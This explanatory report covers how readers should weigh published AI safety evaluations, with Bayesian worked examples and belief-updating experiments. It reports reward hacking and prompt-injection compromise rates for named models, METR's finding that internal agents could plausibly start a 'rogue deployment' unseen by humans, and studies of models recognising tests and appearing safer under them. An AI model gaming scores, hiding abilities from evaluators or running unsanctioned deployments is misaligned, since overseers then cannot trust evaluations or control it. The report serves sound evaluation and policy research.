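# How policymakers and the public update their beliefs on published AI safety evaluation results

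## What gets published about AI safety tests, and who relies on it?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, as do outside organisations and government institutes, and some of the results become public. Legislators, officials, journalists and ordinary citizens rely on these results, often second- or third-hand, to judge how dangerous AI is and what to do about it.

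Someone who reads that a model failed a safety test already has some opinion of the model and should usually revise it slightly. How much they should revise it depends on how good the test was. Few researchers have directly measured how people revise their beliefs in response to AI safety results, and most of those few have used forecasting studies or survey experiments. The research on how people revise their beliefs about other subjects is older and much larger, but it may not apply to AI safety results.

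### The kinds of result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. In November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, used benchmark scores to gauge how fast Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its systems. The Scripps News article *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quoted METR's finding that Anthropic seemed to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. These scores measure capability, but how much harm a capable model does also depends on what people use it for and who can get hold of it.

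In a simulated attack exercise, testers attack the model. The start-up Gray Swan tried 15 indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker disguises malicious instructions and hopes that the model will follow them. UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of compromise, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Other exercises measure whether the model itself can hack. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that during such tests in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked real business and government websites.

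In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with access to an AI model, others attempt it without, and the experimenters compare how well they do. Such a trial can test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare for governments. In a widely noticed passage of its February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that several companies had added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. A hurried reader can easily mistake this failure to rule out a danger for the stronger finding that the danger had been demonstrated.

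Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Gray Swan also ran an alignment test for "reward hacking", where a model exploits gaps in a scoring system to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News reported that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. One Google model therefore came last on this test while another came first on prompt injection, so which company looks "safest" depends on the test.

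An audit examines the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The closest thing to an audit in 2026 was probably METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models. METR concluded that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

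Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and in January 2026 they put the best current practice at the first level. They do not think the third or fourth level is feasible yet, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

### Who publishes, and on what terms

Developers' most visible publication on safety tests is the system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and safeguards. The developer knows the model best and also has the most to lose from a bad result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that system cards can give little detail about how the company reached its results.

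Third-party evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test a model or check the developer's claims. NPR quoted an estimate that there are a few dozen in the world. They include the nonprofits METR, which is among the best known, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Governments also have their own testers, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before launch. CGTN (2026) attributed this policy shift to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model.

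Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually do this through one-off private contracts and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed all this itself, but readers would have to open the disclosure to learn how little time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

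Companies may also ask for cuts to a report. In METR's November report, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of how much development had sped up. For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers have to guess whether anything important was withheld.

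Some evaluators work under paid contracts with the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, but it is also developing a separate set of safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. People in the field disagree about how far such ties compromise the results.

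### Who reads the results, and in what form

Brundage and colleagues list AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the groups that need a reliable way to check developers' claims. An insurer has to price a risk, whereas a legislator has to decide whether a class of companies needs new rules, perhaps years before anyone knows how large the risk is. Bengio and colleagues call the legislator's problem the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

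Most legislators are not specialists. Jefferson Public Radio described lawmakers who want mandatory audits as still learning what evaluators do. Regulators have more technical help, or soon will. In New York, a new state office will review companies' safety plans with an evaluation centre at Binghamton University. Other researchers are best placed to catch a bad test, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their work so that other researchers can do this. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said government should require testing of advanced models, but that doesn't show how many of them have ever looked at a test result.

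Few people outside the field are likely to read these documents in full. The *International AI Safety Report* has a page of key developments and an executive summary before its body of roughly 150 pages. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law, is written for three depths of reading, with chapter introductions that can stand in for the chapters. METR sent its newsletter subscribers only the executive summary of the Frontier Risk Report, and later condensed the findings further for a progress report. Brundage and colleagues propose a formal split, in which company boards and some regulators get full audit reports and everyone else gets a summarised or redacted version.

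Journalists shorten the findings again. Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 indicators, but when UA.News relayed a TechCrunch article about it, the UA.News headline mentioned only one indicator and two companies. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review of the leading AI companies' safety commitments in July 2026 with that headline, a radio segment and 83 words of text. In its headline on METR's November report, Scripps News described Anthropic as "rapidly accelerating". Further down, the article explained that the estimate of a doubled pace concerned well-specified tasks, that METR's team disagreed on some points, and that Anthropic had redacted parts of the report.

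None of these headlines is false, but people who read only the headline get different evidence from people who read the report. Researchers who study how "readers" respond to a result have to specify which group they mean.

### Duties to test and disclose

By early December 2026, several American states legally required disclosure, but very few laws anywhere required developers to let outsiders check what they disclosed.

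According to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois rest on transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's published plan for managing risk) and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to publish transparency reports on their models, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also starts on 1 January 2027 and goes furthest, because it requires annual independent compliance audits. These begin in 2028, according to *United States*, an overview of these rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

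California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that govern who may conduct an audit. They don't require developers to obtain one, though people often describe them as audit requirements. An audit may reduce a developer's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, which also notes that audits are voluntary. NPR reported that the European Union's AI Act likewise recommends outside evaluators without requiring them.

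The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order set up a pre-release review of advanced models with a 30-day window, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August, but the White House would not say whether it would ever publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House promising independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads it as a continuation of self-regulation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports but Congress has not passed, would place outside evaluators inside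 the leading companies.

On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for mandatory state standards and for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The expert panel behind them also wants California to consider having state officials assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). These are still proposals, and the following Monday Newsom asked legislators to pass the package within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

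On 3 December the administration announced that signatories to the White House accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no milestone for publishing the auditor's findings, so more testing may not lead to more published results.

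### Moving too little and moving too much

A legislative aide might think there is a one-in-five chance that a new model could seriously help a novice build a weapon. That is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before she sees the evidence. Her posterior is the probability she gives it after reading an evaluation of the model.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for combining an earlier opinion with new evidence, determines how much a person should change her opinion after seeing a test result. If her earlier opinion and the informativeness of the test imply that she should now be at 50%, she has under-reacted if she has moved up only to 25% and over-reacted if she is almost certain.

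Both terms compare how much a reader's belief changed with how much the evidence justified changing it, so neither measures how worried the reader ends up. A reader whose belief stays the same has made no mistake if the test was too weak to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Two aides who started with very different beliefs can both respond perfectly to the same system card and still disagree.

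## How far should a test result move a reader?

A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a test result should change her belief in a claim. She needs her prior probability that the claim is true and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a test is too weak to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, its results have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her belief.

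### The rule and a worked example

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1:9, one chance that the claim is true against nine that it is false. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Evaluators run a test that flags 80% of the models that have the ability and 10% of the models that lack it, and the test flags the new model. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Her odds go from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%.

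Even when a test is usually right, a model it flags may be more likely to lack the ability than to have it. If 100 out of 1,000 similar models had the ability, the test would flag 80 of them. It would also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 models without the ability. So only 80 of the 170 flagged models, or about 47%, would have it.

If the test doesn't flag the model, the likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 90, or about 0.22, and the reader should lower her estimate to about 2.4%. Before she sees the result, she should expect a flag 17% of the time and a clean result 83% of the time. The average of the two possible estimates, 47% and 2.4%, weighted by those chances, is exactly her original 10%. Bayes' rule always gives this result, so a reader who expects the next test to leave her more worried on average should be more worried already. Most of her revisions should also be small. With this test,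 she should usually lower her estimate by less than eight percentage points.

A reader's starting point matters as much as the quality of the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, illustrates this with a disease that one person in 100,000 has and a test that errs once in 10,000 cases. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, even though the likelihood ratio is about 10,000, because among a million people about 10 ill people and 100 healthy people would test positive. A reader who still thinks a danger is unlikely after an alarming result may have ignored the result or started from a very low prior.

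### When doubt about the test is reasonable

Unlike the reader in the example, readers of a system card usually don't know how often the test errs, and the evaluators may not know either. To measure the error rates directly, evaluators would need a set of models that they already knew, by some other means, to have or lack the ability. Such a set is hard to assemble when only the newest models might have the ability.

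The reader therefore has to guess how well the test works. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that it works as described, flagging 80% of models with the ability and 10% of those without it, and an even chance that it is useless, flagging 10% of models whatever their ability. For a model with the ability, the chance of a flag is then 45%, halfway between 80% and 10%. For a model without it, the chance is still 10%. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 4.5, so a flag raises her estimate that the model has the ability from 10% to about 33%. A colleague who also started at 10% but trusted the test completely would be at 47%, and both would have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

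The same doubt should also weaken good news. If the test doesn't flag the model, this reader's estimate should fall only to about 6.4%, while her colleague's would fall to 2.4%. She can't treat the test as a coin flip when it flags the model and as reliable when it doesn't, unless she has a separate reason to think its errors are mostly false alarms.

A flag should also make the reader slightly more confident that the test works. A working test would flag 17% of models like this one and a useless test only 10%, so her confidence should rise from 50% to about 63%.

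Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give a general reason for such doubts. They argue that people wrongly treat a benchmark score as a direct measurement of a model's ability, when it is an inference about that ability. Nearly all AI benchmarks report a simple average of correct answers, which implicitly relies on classical test theory. This theory, from early twentieth-century research on human testing, treats a score as the test-taker's true ability plus random error. Random errors cancel out over many questions, so the average approaches the true ability.

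Jo and Wilson think this assumption is fairly reasonable for people but bad for current AI systems. Rephrasing a question, changing the model's settings or giving it different background instructions may push its score consistently in one direction. Adding more questions in the same format won't cancel out that error and will only make the score look more precise. Other theories of ability can also give different estimates from the same data. Item response theory, which many modern exams use, accounts for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so two models with the same percentage of correct answers can get different ability estimates.

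This is a good argument for some doubt, but it doesn't establish how much. Jo and Wilson's own experiments deal with one source of error, the phrasing of questions. They don't show that half of safety tests are useless, and a reader who assumes so needs evidence about the particular test.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

If a model completes a dangerous task during an evaluation, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right way to bring the ability out. Evaluators call bringing out a model's abilities elicitation, which includes writing good prompts, giving the model tools and sometimes training it further for the task.

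*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI hacking tools, therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. An outsider with better software, more computing power or better hunches about the model's strengths may get more out of it. The gap can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that, on certain multi-step tasks that models carry out on their own, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. That finding covers older models and particular tasks, so it doesn't settle how large the gap is now, but it suggests that readers should care about details such as SecureBio's four days with Astra.

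Evaluators often fail to bring out an ability that a model has. If a test misses many such models but rarely flags a model that lacks the ability, a reader can reasonably react more strongly to a flag than to a clean result. Suppose the test flags 40% of models that have the ability and 1% of those that lack it. A reader who initially sees a 10% chance that a model has the ability should raise that to about 82% after a flag, but lower it only to about 6% after a clean result.

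A second problem is that the model may recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested the effect of this awareness on four models in English and five Indian languages. When the researchers added an explicit cue that a prompt was part of a safety test, all four models refused more harmful prompts in all six languages. A model that recognises a safety test may therefore look safer than it would be with ordinary users.

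The researchers in that experiment told the models about the test, and a model that changes its behaviour when told about a test may not detect one unaided. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, separates whether models detect a test from whether detecting it changes how safely they behave. Its main argument is that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless evaluators specify which kind of awareness they measured.

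A dangerous model is more likely to get a clean result if it hides its ability. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If every dangerous model recognised the test and hid its ability, while the test wrongly flagged 10% of the other models, a clean result would be very weak evidence of danger, raising the reader's estimate to 11%. Nobody has shown that models behave this way in general, but a reader who thinks it somewhat likely should discount clean results accordingly.

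Even a model that hides nothing can pass a test because the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through a case in which evaluators send a model 520 prompts to learn whether it gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. They get no harmful answers. That would happen about 59% of the time at the higher rate and about 77% of the time at the lower rate, so the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is about 0.77. A reader who had given the higher rate a 10% chance would lower that to about 8%.

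The paper also gives a formula for how many prompts evaluators would need:

number of prompts ≈ −ln(τ) / (p × (1 − r))

Here τ is the target likelihood ratio, p is the higher of the two harm rates, and r is the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one. Matching the ratio of 0.22 from the clean result in the first example would take about 3,000 prompts without one harmful answer. If both harm rates were ten times lower, it would take about 30,000. The calculation treats each prompt as an independent draw with the same chance of harm, which is a simplification because testers who attack a model choose their prompts on purpose.

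Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion about simulated attacks, or red-teaming. They warn that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. The result also depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks they run and which tools the model has. A test that finds no risks is stronger evidence that risks are low when evaluators had generous access and plenty of time, but readers can judge this only if someone publishes the test conditions.

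### From ability to harm

The claims discussed so far are about what a model can do, but policymakers mostly want to know how much harm will follow, and estimating that requires assumptions about people as well as models. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the nonprofit research group GovAI, spells these assumptions out. It estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five uses an engineered virus to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

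Righetti imagines two test results. In the first, a randomised trial finds that 11% of science graduates with AI can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months, compared with 1% without it. In the second, graduates with AI help write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He then multiplies six factors, with separate figures for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else.

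| Factor | Before (doctorates; graduates; others) | After both results |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | No change |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67%; 26%; 26% | No change |
| People who would try in a year, per million | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 |
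| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | No change |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | No change |

The first five factors give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. Righetti's own estimate of the chance rose from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The abstract on GovAI's website gives this second pair of figures as the author's conclusion, so people who read only the abstract will come away with a lower number than those who open the report. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, so their rough agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

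To get from the two test results to the higher estimate, Righetti makes several assumptions that neither result would establish:

- What graduates achieve in a three-month trial carries over to graduates around the world, including the very few who would want to attack.
- AI also helps people outside the trial. It doubles the laboratory success rate of those with doctorates and raises that of people without science degrees tenfold.
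- Once people know that AI improves their chances, those without doctorates become twice as likely to try.
- The share who succeed outside the laboratory stays the same, even though AI now helps with planning. Righetti had already set this figure high on the grounds that anyone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually capable, and he assumes that the two effects roughly cancel.
- An attack is no more likely to become an epidemic than before, and an epidemic is no deadlier.
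- Nobody adds new safeguards.

These assumptions account for much of the estimated increase. Multiplying the central figures in the table gives a baseline of about 0.16% a year. Changing only the graduates' success rate, which the laboratory trial would measure, raises it to about 0.5%. The rest of the rise, to about 1.1%, comes from the assumed effects on other people and on motivation. Righetti considers motivation especially hard to estimate, partly because public records miss some attempts. A reader who accepts the trial's finding in full but rejects those further assumptions could reasonably revise their estimate by much less.

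The estimates are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before the test results and from 0.15% to 13% after them, so the two ranges overlap. His figures may understate the total biological risk from AI with these abilities, because he leaves out other routes to harm, such as attacks by states or larger groups.

### When is a small revision a mistake?

An increase from 0.1% to 0.6% is only half a percentage point, but it makes an epidemic six times as likely. In the first example, a likelihood ratio of 8 moved the reader by 37 points because she started at 10%. A similar ratio moves a reader who starts near zero by very few points. Anyone who measures readers' updates in percentage points will therefore mistake some large revisions for indifference.

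A reader may also have already adjusted her estimate for the result she expects. Suppose she accepts Righetti's estimates and thinks it 80% likely that AI has reached both thresholds. Her estimate of the yearly risk should then be about 0.9% before anyone runs the trials. If they confirm her expectation, it should rise to only about 1.05%. Someone who had never considered the possibility would start at 0.15%, so the same result should raise their estimate much more.

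So a small revision isn't an error by itself. To call it an error, an observer has to know the reader's prior and what she believes about the test. Researchers who measure departures from Bayes' rule in experiments try to fix or record both. Without an experiment, an observer can still work backwards from the revision. Suppose the test in the first example flags a model and a reader moves only from 10% to 15%. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If her only doubt is that the test might be useless, she must give it about one chance in 12 of working. She may have good reason to doubt it that much, perhaps because the evaluators had very little time or the test has failed before. But if she says she thinks the test is probably sound, she has under-reacted.

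## How is under-use of evidence measured, and what do experiments find?

Nobody knows precisely how informative a real AI safety test is, so most experiments on under-reaction use evidence the researchers built themselves, such as a card drawn from one of two decks whose contents everyone knows. The researchers ask each participant for a prior, show the card, ask for a posterior, and compare that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives.

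### Grether's regression

In the earlier example, a test flagged a model. The flag had a likelihood ratio of 8, which should have moved a reader from 10% to about 47%. If she moves only to 25%, she has covered 15 of the required 37 percentage points, or about 40%.

Researchers usually measure the change in the logarithm of the odds instead. A result with a given likelihood ratio should change this logarithm by the same amount for every reader, whatever her prior, so researchers can pool data from people with different priors. This reader's odds rose from 1:9 to 1:3, a factor of 3, when they should have risen by a factor of 8. The logarithm of 3 is about 53% of the logarithm of 8, so she made about 53% of the required change.

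One revision can't show why she fell short. With many revisions, from different priors and on evidence of different strengths, researchers can fit an equation that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980:

log(posterior odds) = a + b × log(likelihood ratio) + c × log(prior odds)

- The coefficient b is the weight a person gives the new evidence. Bayes' rule requires 1. A lower value means that she gives the evidence too little weight, and a higher value too much.
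- The coefficient c is the weight she gives her own prior. Bayes' rule again requires 1. A lower value, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, pulls her towards 50% whatever the evidence.
- The constant a is a pull towards one answer regardless of evidence or prior, such as wishful thinking. Under Bayes' rule it is 0.

If the reader in the example has no such pull and gives her prior its full weight, her b is 0.53. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) give two possible explanations for a b below 1. A person may know how informative the evidence is but fail to apply Bayes' rule, or she may apply the rule correctly to a mistaken estimate of how informative the evidence is.

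A study that leaves out c can get the direction of a reader's error wrong. Suppose a reader with a b of 0.5 and a c of 0.8 starts at 10% and sees a weak result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She should move to about 14%, but she moves to about 17%. She seems to have over-reacted to the result, although she gave it only half the weight it deserved, because she also gave too little weight to her low starting estimate. This problem matters most for claims that readers start out thinking improbable, as many do with AI catastrophes.

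### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Psychologists began running these experiments in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. Participants knew the mix of colours in each of two bags, saw chips from one of them, and judged which bag it was. Their judgments usually moved in the right direction but not far enough, an error psychologists named conservatism. Benjamin (2018) reviewed the decades of work that followed in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and concluded that under-reaction was by far more common than over-reaction.

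Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that nobody had tested how people respond to weaker evidence. The review covered 21 papers and about 500 experimental conditions, but whenever participants saw a single chip or card, its likelihood ratio was at least 1.5.

In one experiment, 500 people judged evidence of 16 different strengths, with likelihood ratios from 1.02 to about 20. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. They under-reacted to cards with a likelihood ratio of 2 or more, as in older studies. They showed no clear error in either direction for ratios between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5 they over-reacted, and they treated the weakest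 cards as about twice as strong as they were.

In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) fitted a curve to these answers. If the strength of a piece of evidence is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the average participant acted as if

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table applies the curve to four pieces of evidence.

| True likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio people act on | Share of the required step |
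|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 155% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 8 | 4.6 | 74% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 68% |

In the earlier example, a reader who followed this curve and gave her prior its proper weight would move from 10% to about 34% after seeing the flag, instead of to 47%.

Augenblick and colleagues explain over-reaction and under-reaction to evidence in the same way. People often know which way a piece of evidence points without knowing how strong it is. Someone who had no idea of its strength would treat every piece as moderately strong, and so would over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. Most people have a rough estimate of the strength, which they sensibly adjust towards a moderate value because they know it is rough, so they make smaller errors in the same directions.

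If that is the reason, people with a vaguer sense of the evidence should make larger errors. Participants whose answers were more erratic did err more in both directions, as did those who scored lower on a short reasoning test. Participants also improved over the twelve rounds. A follow-up that varied the prior between one in four and one in two found the same pattern, along with a modest amount of base-rate neglect.

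The card experiments resembled a maths exam and offered little reward for accuracy, since only five participants won a bonus. The researchers therefore asked 500 basketball fans to judge a team's chance of winning as an imaginary game went on. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, but the same basket in the fourth is strong evidence. On average, the fans over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter and under-reacted to them in the fourth.

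They also looked at betting and financial markets, where nobody can say how far a piece of news should have moved a price, so they used a property of Bayes' rule that holds for any likelihood ratio. If p is a person's estimate, p × (1 − p) measures her uncertainty, and when she follows Bayes' rule, her average squared change in p equals the average fall in that uncertainty. The reader who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09. She expects to end at either 47% or 2.4%, which leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.062. That is a fall of 0.028, which matches her average squared change. Someone whose average squared change is larger than the average fall in her uncertainty is over-reacting on average, and if it is smaller she is under-reacting.

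In more than five million sports bets and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was not very informative about it, and too little near the end, when news was very informative. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect record of belief. The method could still be useful for AI because researchers could apply it to a large set of repeated AI risk forecasts without having to agree on how informative each safety result was.

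It is uncertain whether this pattern carries over to AI safety results. If it does, readers will overreact to a small gain on one benchmark and underreact to a large, well-run uplift trial. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people notice the evidence, know which way it points, can roughly judge its strength, and realise that their judgement is rough. Readers of safety results may not know which way the evidence points. For example, when a model may have recognised that it was being tested, even a specialist can be unsure whether a result that shows no problems is good news.

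Evidence about safety also tends to arrive in batches, and people seem to handle batches badly. Participants who saw three cards at once gave them less weight than one card that justified the same answer, although everyone had seen the single cards first and may just have become more cautious. Participants also misjudged how much evidence to buy. Most bought at least one card even when each was too weak to be worth its price, and 81% bought fewer than three when the cards were strong enough to justify buying three.

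Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, propose that people misjudge evidence because they pay too little attention to the features that determine its strength. Neglecting one feature produces the familiar pattern, but neglecting several can make people over-react to both weak and strong evidence. A reader of an uplift trial must consider several features, including the number of participants, the size of the difference between the groups and how closely the task resembled a real attack. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers had filed in advance) that people update less when they overestimate the accuracy of their own beliefs, and that they respond less to evidence that is costlier to obtain. A long technical report takes time and effort to read, even if it is free.

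### Learning how accurate an AI is

A few experiments are closer to this report's subject because they let people find out how well an AI performs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to rely on the assistant, learned whether it had been right, and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

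How far one wrong answer should lower that estimate depends on how firmly a person holds it. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after a right answer and after a wrong one, and inferred from the replies how firmly they held their estimates. If someone's replies imply that her trust in the assistant is 70%, held as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, one wrong answer should lower it to about 64%.

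In this preregistered study, people moved their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The slope was 0.52, where 1 would match Bayes' rule, so the person in the example would drop only to about 67%. This estimate uses the 3,430 updates, out of 7,200 rounds, for which participants' earlier replies passed the strictest consistency checks. Looser checks let in more updates and gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

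People also carried their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in it started the next about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because the participants believed they were dealing with one system, and a system that is bad at grammar may well be worse at other things too. A rational user would start afresh only if they were sure that the tasks had nothing in common.

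In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed their data and found that 67.3% of the changes in belief were exactly zero. Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949, close to what Bayes' rule requires. Participants usually left their estimate where it was, and when they changed it, they changed it by about the right amount, rather than giving every answer half its proper weight.

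The 0.949 figure covers only the reports that moved, which favours large revisions, so it doesn't prove that people reason well once they start revising. Biswas and colleagues warn against reading it as a learning rate. People who reported no change may still have changed their beliefs slightly. Many of the required revisions were small, and someone whose estimate falls from 70% to 68% may not bother to move the slider.

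In July 2026 Kovach and colleagues reported an experiment that is closer to an evaluator publishing a test's error rates. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. About half knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The rest learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and with every verdict they saw a reminder that it correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

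This information changed one of participants' stated beliefs about the AI. Those who received it estimated that the AI was right 70.9% of the time when it said "over 21", compared with 65.1% among the others. The true figure was 73.3%. Estimates of its overall accuracy hardly differed, at 68.2% with the information and 67.0% without it. Those who received the information revised their answers about the faces in much the same way as people who had received none.

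If readers of safety results behave like this, publishing a test's error rates may improve what they say about the test without changing how they use it. But the participants who received the information only partly absorbed it. When asked afterwards about the AI's overall accuracy, they were still wrong by about 14 points on average, compared with about 18 for the others. Readers who had fully absorbed a test's error rates might use them more.

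Fitting Grether's equation to all 60,252 pairs of answers gave a b of 0.51 and a c of 0.78. That looks like under-reaction, and it is close to the slope in the experiment with the scripted assistant. But behaviour again varied widely around the average, this time depending on people's initial beliefs.

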